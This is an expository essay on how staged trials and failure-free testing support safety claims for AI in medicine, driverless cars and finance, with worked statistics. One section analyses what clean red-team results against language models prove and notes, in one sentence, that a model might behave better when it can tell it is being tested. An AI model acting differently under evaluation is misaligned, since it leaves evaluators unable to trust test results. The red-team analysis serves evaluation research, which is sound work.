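# When staged evidence justifies trust in AI systems in medicine, transport and finance

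## What is staged evidence, and what can it be evidence for?

Organisations usually introduce AI into hospitals, onto roads or into financial firms in stages. They test the system on stored data, run it silently alongside staff, let it help under supervision, let it act alone within tight limits, and only then use it widely. A stage is a period of testing or use with fixed limits on who bears the risk, where, and under what supervision. The results of each stage are meant to justify moving to the next.

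The practice addresses a problem with driverless cars that Koopman and Wagner described in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that only a fleet in ordinary service covers enough distance to establish how safe the cars are, yet a company needs a reason to think they are safe before it deploys them. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 10 million miles of road testing, 100 million miles of recorded driving and 10 billion simulated miles. Even if the road tests pass without incident, a good share of the events that each occur once in 100 million miles will be missing from the recordings, and so from any simulation built on them. Together, those missing events will occur in service more often than once in 100 million miles.

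Staging does not abolish this circle. It makes the first step smaller, because a pilot that goes wrong hurts fewer people than a launch that goes wrong. But a pilot is still a deployment, and as Koopman and Wagner point out, somebody must still decide that the car is safe enough for one. (Their own proposal, "positive trust balance", accepts more uncertainty at launch in return for close monitoring afterwards.)

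"Trust" can mean an attitude, such as a doctor's willingness to rely on a program, or the reliance that the evidence warrants, and the two can easily differ. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) cites research in which both patients and clinicians overrated confident, well-phrased answers from language models, even when the answers were inaccurate or unsafe. The preprint, which comes partly from the company healthPrecision, offers a framework and no trial, but it usefully frames the issue as what a system may do at a given level of evidence. Whether staged evidence justifies trust depends on how much reliance the evidence warrants, which a survey of how people feel about a system cannot establish.

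### From stored data to wide use

Published schemes differ in their number of stages but agree fairly well on the order. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* applies SALIENT, a framework for hospitals whose stages are definition, a retrospective study, a silent trial, a pilot, and a large trial or roll-out. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* describes six stages, including a separate one for testing on data from other places and later dates.

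Developers first test the system on stored data, such as old scans, logged drives replayed in a simulator, or past prices (in finance, a backtest), so nobody's treatment, journey or money is at stake. These tests show whether the system can do the task at all, which groups it serves badly, and where to set the threshold for an alarm. They are weak evidence about how the conditions surrounding the task will affect its performance. *TRIAGE*, a review of diagnostic AI, warns that offline results can substantially overstate reliability in clinics, where staff are short of time, patient information is incomplete and image quality varies. Old records also do not show how people would have reacted to the system, because it was not in use when they were made.

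In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but its output affects nothing. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list other names for it, including "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation"; engineers often call it shadow mode. Because the mix of cases and the data feeds are real, the trial can reveal faults that a tidy dataset conceals. *High Time for Pathology AI* includes slow response, incompatible data and failures under routine conditions among these faults, and adds that a silent trial cannot directly establish whether the tool reduces pathologists' workload. Nobody sees the output during the trial, so it cannot change how they work. This limitation is greater on the road. If the human driver brakes, the scene changes, and the log cannot show what would have happened if the software had been in control.

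Silent trials are also only as good as the answers researchers mark them against. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes a kidney swell, and its researchers counted a case as real if the patient had surgery. The decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes, so a model could score well by matching local habits. Many studies do less checking than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and kept 75. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer compared the outputs with what was clinically true in that setting, and the reviewers found no formal guidelines for running such a trial. A silent trial therefore gives only weak assurance unless the reader knows what it measured.

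In supervised use, a person can overrule the system's output, such as a radiologist reading a marked scan, a safety driver with hands near the wheel, or a trader approving orders. Patients and road users now bear some risk, but the supervisor can catch mistakes before they cause harm. This is the first stage at which researchers can observe overrides, alarm fatigue and automation bias (the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it). However, they are measuring the combined performance of the system and its supervisor. A clean record might be due to a good system or an alert supervisor, and separating the two takes extra work, such as reconstructing what a car would have done if the driver had not braked.

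In limited independent use, the system acts without a person checking each decision, but it is restricted in other ways, for instance to a few streets or one drug. This is still unusual in medicine. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and found 184 trials of systems that adjust treatment without a person reviewing every step. Of these, 125 concerned blood glucose in diabetes, where a sensor gives constant feedback on whether the last dose was right. Few medical tasks provide such feedback. This stage yields direct evidence about the unsupervised system, but from a small population and a narrow setting, and it is usually too short for rare disasters to show up. On the road, it also endangers pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

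Wide use with monitoring finally provides enough cases to reveal rare failures and problems that develop slowly, such as a drift in the kind of patient doctors send for the test. Some of this evidence consists of injuries and losses, and everyone the system reaches bears the risk. Comparison also gets harder, because once every hospital in a region has the tool, there may be no similar group without it. Coverage can be a problem too. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025), a preprint on AI in public services, observes that pilots often begin in well-resourced places, such as large hospitals, and that deployment then extends to services with too few staff and unstable networks.

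Most registered trials of medical AI are early in this sequence. Of the 8,532 AI trials that Rokach counted up to the end of April 2026, 38% were tests on stored data and 21% were silent. The median trial enrolled 193 people. Language models sorted the trials into these categories, so the percentages are approximate, but under any plausible correction, a large share of the trials do not test what happens when clinicians act on the AI's output.

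### Drug trials as the model

Many of these schemes borrow from the testing of medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the phases in its public guide *Step 3*. Phase 1 gives a drug to 20 to 100 people for several months to find out how much the body tolerates and what the acute side effects are. Phase 2 lasts up to two years and includes up to several hundred patients, too few to show whether the drug will be beneficial. Phase 3 tests for benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years and produces most of the safety data, since smaller studies can miss less common side effects. Phase 4 follows several thousand patients after approval.

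About 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. Much of the authority of drug trials comes from this attrition, because passing a test is little evidence about any one candidate if nearly every candidate passes. A scheme that copies the phases will not necessarily reject as many candidates.

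*Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), written entirely by IBM employees, pairs the phases of drug testing with parallel phases for AI. The equivalent of finding the dose is choosing a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms. The equivalent of toxicity is biased output, or correct output that users misread. Phase 3 remains a clinical trial, and phase 4 becomes surveillance for declining performance. *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (Hernandez-Boussard, Landman and colleagues, 2025) also moves from safety to efficacy and then to effectiveness against an existing standard.

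The comparison with drug trials fails in two places. A drug's molecule stays the same from phase 1 trials to sale, while developers retrain and patch AI software, sometimes in the middle of a trial. The hospital or bank that uses the system also may not control these changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many applications rely on another company's language model, which that company can update without notice. Park and colleagues concede that an adaptive system might have to repeat several phases at once.

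The other difference is how much the effect depends on the user. A pill works much the same whoever prescribes it, but a warning on a screen helps only if a nurse notices it, understands it and acts on it. The same program can therefore help on one ward and be useless on the next. Park and colleagues conclude that a trial of a tool meant to assist people should compare people who have the tool with people who don't. Comparing the doctor with the algorithm doesn't show whether the tool helps the doctor.

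### What a claim has to contain

A trial can test a reliability claim, which is a claim that a specific harmful event happens less often than a given rate, with a given confidence, under given conditions of use. "The system is safe" is too vague to test this way because it doesn't specify what would count as failure.

Choosing which event to count takes judgement. Koopman and Wagner observe that people usually compare cars by deaths, but argue for also counting major and minor injuries, and perhaps property damage. The rate needs a unit, such as miles or scans, and the number chosen needs a justification. Cars are usually compared with human drivers, but the result depends on which drivers. A national average includes drunk drivers and icy roads, so a fleet that avoids bad weather could beat it without driving especially well. A low total can also hide a shift of risk from passengers to pedestrians.

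Confidence here has its statistical meaning. At 95% confidence, if the true rate were at the limit or worse, evidence this favourable would occur at most 5% of the time. The conditions of use are the places, people, tasks and supervision for which the claim holds. For vehicles, engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. A careful claim also includes the software version.

The table turns the vague sentence into one testable claim for each sector. The figures are illustrations and do not come from any standard.

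| Sector | Harmful event | Rate | Confidence | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The system marks a chest X-ray as normal although it shows a lung cancer that doctors confirm within a year | Fewer than 5 in 100 such X-rays | 95% | Adults at two named hospitals; a radiologist also reads every film |
| Transport | A crash that injures someone | Fewer than 1 per million miles | 95% | No driver; mapped streets in one city; speeds up to 40 mph; no snow or ice |
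| Finance | A trading program loses more in a day than its agreed limit | Fewer than 1 trading day in 500 | 95% | Shares of large companies on one exchange; capped positions; a trader who can switch it off |

None of these claims fully covers safety. The X-ray claim leaves out false alarms, which send healthy people for further scans, and a hospital would want a separate claim about those. But each claim can turn out false, and is specific enough for us to tell which stage could support it. A silent trial can show how many cancers the X-ray system misses, because it uses real patients and films, but it can't show that radiologists miss fewer cancers with the system's help. Miles driven with a safety driver on board are evidence about the transport claim only when combined with an argument about what would have happened without the driver.

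### Gates, indicators and safety cases

A gate is the decision between two stages to move on, stay or go back, based on criteria fixed beforehand. Fixing them early matters because people who have spent two years on a project can find encouragement in almost any set of results. In a hiring example from *The Evidence Ladder*, an employer tries a screening tool in two business units for six months, and pauses it in the affected jobs if the selection rate for any group falls below an agreed level for two weeks running. In health, the Google-led paper *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) rejects universal cut-offs and recommends that clinicians and developers together set the pass marks for each application according to its clinical risk.

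*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) shows what a full set of gates might look like, using the example of osteoporosis care divided among nine AI components. One component estimates bone density from routine CT scans, and another proposes treatment. In the first phase, developers validate each component by itself. In the second, the whole system runs silently, and the hospital records which components would have run, which safety blocks fired and how often the proposed course differed from the clinicians'. In the third, clinicians use the system in a prospective study but keep the final say, and researchers measure overrides and workload as well as accuracy. The fourth phase is monitoring, with triggers agreed in advance for suspending or retiring a component. Every transition between phases requires acceptance criteria, named owners,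 a way to roll back and a list of unresolved risks.

Xu and colleagues state that a successful silent phase does not by itself justify switching the system on. They also require separate evidence for the combined pathway, because two components that each passed their tests may assume different patient groups or define an outcome differently. Their design has no patients or results yet, and it keeps clinicians in control throughout, so the system never reaches independent use. In the wider literature, criteria for returning a system to an earlier stage are less developed than those for advancing it. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* finds that existing frameworks do not specify when a monitoring signal should trigger a formal re-evaluation.

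The evidence at a gate can come from lagging or leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts the harm itself, such as injuries, missed cancers or financial losses. A leading indicator counts something more frequent that ought to predict the harm, such as near misses, takeovers by the safety driver or breaches of a trading limit. Before launch, developers have little besides leading indicators. Koopman and Wagner want companies to keep using them after launch, as aviation does, because no developer should wait for several fatal crashes before fixing a fault. If near misses greatly outnumber crashes, engineers can learn from them sooner. But a leading indicator may not predict harm reliably. Takeovers may fall because the car has improved or because the safety driver is less alert, and developers need enough lagging data to check whether changes in takeovers match changes in harm.

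A safety case joins these pieces into a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee and colleagues describe its usual parts as claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. A reader can check the arguments for unsupported steps, such as inferring that a car is safe without a driver from the miles it drove under supervision. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British NHS service that ran its X-ray system in shadow mode, with the output hidden from radiologists, and used the findings to prepare a safety case before the system could influence care.

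Safety cases come from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, where engineers work from a precise specification and the design then stays fixed. Lee and colleagues argue that neither assumption holds for AI, because developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and its behaviour can change with an update or a new setting. They would therefore keep revising the case after approval as test results and monitoring data come in.

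## How much trouble-free use does a safety claim need?

Suppose a hospital runs an AI system on n cases and the harmful event it fears never happens. If the true chance of the event is p in each case, the chance of one clean case is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants to know the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with its record. Statisticians usually draw the line where a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

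(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate after n clean trials, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A claim that the rate is below p therefore needs about 3/p clean trials. The 3 becomes 0.7 at 50% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the trials are independent. Ten films of the same patient give the hospital less information than films of ten patients. The value of p must also stay constant, so the trial needs the same mix of cases as real use, and nobody can change the system partway through. Staff must also notice every event. If they detect only half, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. Every calculation below relies on these assumptions, and real trials rarely meet all of them.

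In a safety test, "95% confidence" means that a bad system would pass at most 5% of the time. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that this is very different from a 95% probability that a system which passed is safe. Suppose that out of 100 systems, 90 fail at exactly the limiting rate and 10 never fail. On average, 4.5 of the 90 pass by luck, along with all 10 good ones, so almost a third of the systems that pass are bad. Getting from a test result to a probability of safety requires some prior confidence, which the next section covers.

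### What a trial can settle

The rule gives the amount of trouble-free use needed for each of the three illustrative claims in the previous section. To show that an X-ray system misses fewer than 5 in 100 lung cancers, a hospital needs to test it on 59 films that show a cancer, with no misses. If one film in 100 shows a cancer, the hospital has to collect about 5,900 films and then wait a year to learn which patients had the disease. The driverless car needs about 3 million miles without an injury crash. The trading program needs 1,497 days without breaching its loss limit, or almost six years of trading. The rule's assumptions are least plausible for the trading program, because large losses cluster in turbulent periods and markets do not stay the same for six years.

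The next table gives the number of clean trials for claims of increasing strictness. The examples are illustrations.

| Claimed rate | Example of the event | Clean trials needed (95%) | What could supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | A diagnostic system misses a cancer | 299 cases of cancer | A study at a few hospitals |
| 1 in 10,000 | A dosing program recommends a dangerous dose | 29,956 recommendations | A long silent trial at several hospitals, if someone checks every dose |
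| 1 in 100 million | A death, per mile driven | About 300 million miles | A large fleet already in service |
| 1 in a billion | A catastrophic failure of flight software, per hour | About 3 billion hours | No test before service |

An ordinary trial can therefore settle a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and a large trial can settle a claim of 1 in 10,000. For a claim of 1 in 100 million, the developer can gather enough evidence only after deploying the system, which is the circular problem that Koopman and Wagner described.

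### What a clean red-team result proves

The same arithmetic applies to red-teaming of language models, in which evaluators send a model prompts designed to provoke harmful output and count how often the prompts succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out what evaluators can conclude when no prompt succeeds. The preprint has one author, from the research lab of the company APIsec, and its mathematics is deliberately elementary.

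Kaur's main example is a run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set. If none of them produces a harmful response, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That supports a claim of 1 in 100 but gives almost no support to a claim of 1 in 10,000, because a model with that harm rate would pass all 520 prompts about 95% of the time.

To measure how far a clean result should change someone's mind, Kaur compares two possibilities. Either the model has an unacceptable harm rate, pᵤ, or it has an acceptable one, pₛ. After n clean prompts, the odds that the model is unacceptable are multiplied by

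Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

These figures assume that the acceptable failure rate is half the unacceptable one. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds that the system has that rate by 0.07. If it is 1 in 1,000, they multiply the odds by 0.77, which would hardly change anyone's mind. Dividing the odds by ten takes 458 clean prompts at an unacceptable rate of 1 in 100 and 46,049 at 1 in 10,000.

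Kaur uses these results to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and adds that at a harm rate of 1 in 100 a clean sheet is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is correct, but a single failure also favours the better model, though less strongly, because with 520 prompts the worse model would produce about five harmful responses on average and the better one two or three. When the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 750, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean sheet. A failure that evaluators can reproduce also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, which a clean sheet cannot rule out.

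Independence is a problem here because evaluators often write many prompts from the same template. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between responses within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of just 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the 520 prompts are worth roughly 150 independent ones. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each in the light of the last reply, has run only one trial. But it can be a very informative trial. If such an attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure divides the odds by nine, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts would at an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000. (Kaur chose these success rates as an illustration. Measuring them would require a model known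 to be unsafe, and few laboratories report such a test.)

The prompts also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two public prompt sets with 9,089 questions from real users and found that the test prompts were over three times more similar to each other than to the users' questions. A bound from the test prompts therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use without further argument. It also doesn't apply if the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested.

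### How many miles without a death?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To match that rate with 95% confidence, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

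The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. It is 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level that Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, and 422 million at 99%. Claims about more common events require far less driving, with 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

By 2015, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles without a death. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 230 deaths per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human rate. The record was therefore compatible with an excellent car and with a terrible one. (Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has since driven many times as far, and its record comes up later.)

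Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it is enough only if nobody is killed. A car that killed people at half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, so it would usually fail the test. At a tenth of the human rate, its chance of passing would be 74%.

A developer can allow for some deaths by driving further. Let m be the expected number of deaths if the fleet's rate were exactly the human one. The chance of no deaths is then e⁻ᵐ, and the chance of one or none is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m). For the second chance to be 5%, m must be 4.74 rather than the 3.00 required with no deaths, so the fleet must drive about 435 million miles. Allowing two deaths adds m²/2 inside the bracket and raises the requirement to about 578 million miles. The first death adds 160 million miles to the requirement and the second about 140 million.

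These totals assume the car stays the same after a death. Zhao and colleagues point out that a fatal failure may force a redesign, which could make the earlier miles obsolete as evidence.

### Looking at the results more than once

The totals of 435 and 578 million miles are also valid only if the developer decided in advance how many deaths to allow. Suppose instead that it plans for 275 million miles, but a death occurs and it extends the test to 435 million. After another death, it extends the test to 578 million. Each target is correct on its own, but the car has had three chances to pass. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 5% chance of passing at the first target, a further 2.6% at the second and 1.8% at the third, for a total of 9.4%. If the developer could keep extending the test without limit, that car would eventually pass.

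People who test growing data repeatedly and stop once they like the answer are more likely to reach a false conclusion. With five evenly spaced looks, each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false conclusion is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%. Five separate experiments would give 23%, but repeated looks raise the chance less because they share data. Staged programmes are especially prone to this error because every gate is another look at the evidence and another chance to go ahead.

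Under the original plan, a manager could check the death count every morning without increasing the error, because the car can pass only at 275 million miles with a count of zero. The error grows when a check gives the car another chance to pass.

Group-sequential designs, common in drug trials, schedule the looks in advance and divide the 5% among them. Pocock's version uses the same threshold for every look, about 1.6% each if there are five. O'Brien and Fleming's version makes the first look extremely strict, so that only an overwhelming result ends the trial early, and leaves about 4% for the last. This suits a gate where going ahead too soon would be harmful, and the final test is nearly as easy to pass as it would have been without the earlier looks.

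Abraham Wald devised a test during the Second World War that allows a decision at any point. The tester chooses two rates and keeps a running ratio of how probable the data are under each. If the rates are the human death rate and half that rate, the ratio in favour of the safer rate after k deaths in n hundred million miles is (½)ᵏ × e^(0.545n). Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of passing a car at the human rate and a 20% risk of failing a car at half of it. Under Wald's limits, the car then passes if the ratio reaches 16 and fails if it falls to 0.21. A car with no deaths passes at 509 million miles, and each death adds 127 million. A car with three deaths in the first 95 million miles fails. A deathless car must drive further than the 275 million miles required by a test that allows no deaths, but under Wald's test a car can still pass after a few deaths. On average, his test also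 reaches a decision sooner than a test of fixed length with the same risks.

Always-valid methods do not require a stopping rule. If the car is no safer than a human driver, the chance that Wald's ratio will *ever* reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks and whatever makes them stop. In the same example, a car with no deaths would reach 20 at about 550 million miles. Being able to look at any time requires the extra distance, but it makes these methods useful for monitoring after launch, when nobody knows how long the data will keep coming. Like the other corrections, they correct only for repeated looks, not for unreported crashes or a change in the software.

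### Wide and narrow advantages over people

Passing a benchmark with no deaths is different from detecting a modest improvement. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it beats the human death rate, H, when its true rate is lower by a fraction A. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the better car passes, their formula simplifies to

n ≈ 6.2 × (1 − A)/(A² × H)

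The number of deaths varies by chance from one test to another, so the fleet must drive far enough to distinguish a real difference from that variation. The A² matters most because halving the difference roughly quadruples the distance. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet needs about 11 billion miles, which would take 100 cars 518 years. If they are 5% safer, it needs 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years. Even then, the result would show only that the cars are safer than human drivers, not how much safer.

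The formula becomes inaccurate for large safety advantages because its approximation needs a fair number of deaths. Exact calculation gives about 1.8 billion miles for a car with half the human death rate. For a car with a tenth of the human rate, 435 million miles with at most one death are enough. A claim of tenfold improvement, if true, is therefore much easier to test than a claim to be slightly better than human drivers.

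Kalra and Paddock call their own figures optimistic because they treat the human fatality rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because vehicles improved. They also cite an estimate that 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported. If the fleet reports every minor crash and human drivers don't, the fleet will look worse than it is. When the human rate is uncertain, the fleet also has to drive more miles to support a safety claim, because chance affects both of the rates being compared.

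Testers can reduce the distance in two ways. They can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the car isn't worse than human drivers by more than a small margin. This takes fewer miles if the car is actually better. They can also count events more common than deaths. To detect a 20% improvement, the fleet needs 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. But we can't determine from injury or crash rates how many people the cars will kill, because a car could have fewer minor crashes and still handle rare, violent ones badly.

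### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

Some industries require much lower failure rates than road transport. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. They note that even at that rate, the probability of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years is about 0.1. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a weaker requirement for each could make the total risk unacceptable.

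Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years. One failure is too few for a reliable conclusion, and a test designed around three failures would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

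One way engineers have tried to get around this is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In figures Littlewood and Strigini give from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long period without failures.

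Another approach is redundancy, in which three teams write separate programs for the same task and the system follows the majority. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing for independence directly is no easier than testing the whole system. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

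A hospital can underestimate how many cancers it will miss if it assumes that an AI system and a radiologist make independent errors. If each misses 5% of cancers, independence would mean that together they miss only 0.25%, but the true figure could be close to 5% if both tend to miss the same faint tumours.

Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs slowly in normal use. Butler and Finelli show that if a system takes one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, reaching the strictest level would take about 1.3 years. Flight control software takes ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate would save no time. Littlewood and Strigini agree in a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but they add that the doubt then shifts to the test itself, such as whether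 the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. For an AI system that reads scans or drives in traffic, producing millions of realistic cases with known correct answers may be harder than running them.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists how much failure-free use various claims need and notes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate through such use.

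An aircraft's software may well meet its requirement even though nobody can show it by testing. Some engineers conclude from the limits of testing that numerical targets for software are pointless, while others cite those limits to defend certification based on good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions in their review, because good practice does not guarantee an extremely low failure rate, and without probabilities there is no clear way to compare sets of practices. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

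Testing combined with other evidence, such as design analysis, supports stronger claims than testing alone. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini judged that even this combination fell well short of what some applications required, often by several orders of magnitude. In those cases, the remaining choices are to keep the system out of service, deploy it with limited confidence, or openly accept a weaker requirement, at least in the early years. They regard the last choice as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which should not be justified by overstating technical evidence.

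## How much can evidence from earlier stages count?

In the previous section's example, 90 of 100 systems were bad, and so were almost a third of those that passed the test. If only 10 are bad, each with the same 5% chance of passing, an average of 0.5 bad systems pass along with 90 good ones. A system that passes then has less than a 1% chance of being bad. A system that passes the same test is therefore much more likely to be good when most of the systems were good to begin with. If evidence from earlier stages shows that a system is probably good, it can reduce the testing needed at the next stage.

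Bayesian statistics provides the rule for combining the two. In the Bayesian sense, 95% confidence that a car's death rate is below a limit means a 95% probability that it is, given what the assessor knows. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible rates before the new results come in. The rule is simplest in odds (a probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1):

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of this result if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

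When failures are rare, a clean record changes an assessor's confidence slowly. A car that matches human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles has a 90% chance of driving 10 million miles without a death, and a car a hundred times safer has a 99.9% chance. A clean record over that distance therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the safer car by only 1.11. An assessor who began 90% sure of having the safer car ends up 91% sure, and one who began 10% sure ends up 11% sure. Each conclusion still depends mostly on the assessor's starting belief, whereas hundreds of deaths would have let both estimate the rate directly and roughly agree.

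A prior that looks neutral doesn't solve the problem. One common choice treats every death rate from 0 to 1 per mile as equally likely, which implies a 99% probability that the car kills someone more than once every 100 miles. Zhao and colleagues warn that convenient priors add unjustified assumptions, and that the conclusion is very sensitive to them when there are few or no failures.

### Reasoning from a partial belief

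In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, then works out the least favourable conclusion consistent with it. In Zhao and colleagues' version for cars, that partial prior is a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is at or below this target". The target is written ε and the prior confidence θ. The claim under test uses a less strict limit, p. The assessor also sets a floor, which affects the result only if someone dies during testing. The floor is the lowest physically possible death rate, which is above zero because even perfect software cannot stop a tyre bursting.

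Infinitely many priors fit this belief, since it doesn't specify how the probability is spread below ε or above it. The theorem identifies the prior that gives the claim the least support, and the proof has three steps:

1. Any prior that fits can be replaced by one with just three possible rates that gives the same answer. One rate is at or below ε, one is between ε and p, and one is above p.
2. A car with the middle rate would satisfy the claim, so any probability there helps it. The least favourable prior moves all of that probability above p.
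3. The two remaining rates go where they hurt the claim most. If there have been no deaths, the good car's rate is exactly ε, because a good car is then least likely to produce a clean record. The bad car's rate is just above p, where a bad car is most likely to produce one.

After n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are then at least

θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ ≈ θ/(1 − θ) × exp(n(p − ε))

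Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a prior with only two exact rates is a pessimistic interpretation of the evidence that the assessor's stated belief allows. The assessor doesn't have to believe that the car has one of those two rates. The more details of the prior an assessor can defend, the less pessimistic the answer becomes and the closer it gets to the ordinary Bayesian one.

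### From 69 million miles to 476 million

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that a driverless car is at least as safe as a human driver. They set ε at a hundredth of the human death rate and require a 95% probability, or odds of 19 to 1. With θ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and must roughly double, which takes 69 million miles without a death. With θ = 0.1, they start at 1 to 9 and must grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. The classical method requires 275 million miles regardless of the assessor's prior beliefs.

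The table adds some other values of θ from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the target (θ) | Deathless miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | None |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident in the claim needs about as many test miles as the classical method. At 95%, the claim already has enough support before the road test, so the test adds nothing to the decision. Between those values, small differences in judgement greatly change the required distance. For example, lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles it.

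The figure of 69 million miles is also less favourable than it appears, because most of the confidence comes from the prior. The assessor must already be 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and the road test then makes it 95% probable only that the car is as safe as one. However, the target can be less ambitious. With θ = 0.9, the test requires 76 million miles if ε is a tenth of the human rate and 137 million if it is half. A developer would do better to establish a high θ for a tenfold improvement than to argue for a hundredfold one.

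After one death, with θ = 0.9 and ε at a hundredth of the human rate, the formula requires about 1.56 billion miles to support the same claim, compared with 435 million by the classical method. Zhao and colleagues set the floor on the death rate at one per quadrillion miles, and after a death the least favourable prior puts the good car's rate at that floor. A car that safe would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of killing anyone over the whole distance, so the death is strong evidence that the car is the bad one. Raising the floor to one death per trillion miles would reduce the requirement to about 920 million miles, but the assessor would have to show that no car could be safer than that.

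No amount of testing supports a claim stricter than ε. The assessor has said that the car probably meets the target but not by how much, so the least favourable prior allows for a car that only just meets it. If ε is one death per 9 billion miles, no number of clean miles can support a claim of one per 10 billion. Claims slightly weaker than ε also need many miles, because p − ε is then tiny. Once p is within about a third of ε, this method needs more miles than the classical one. A claim stricter than ε requires separate evidence that the car meets a stricter target.

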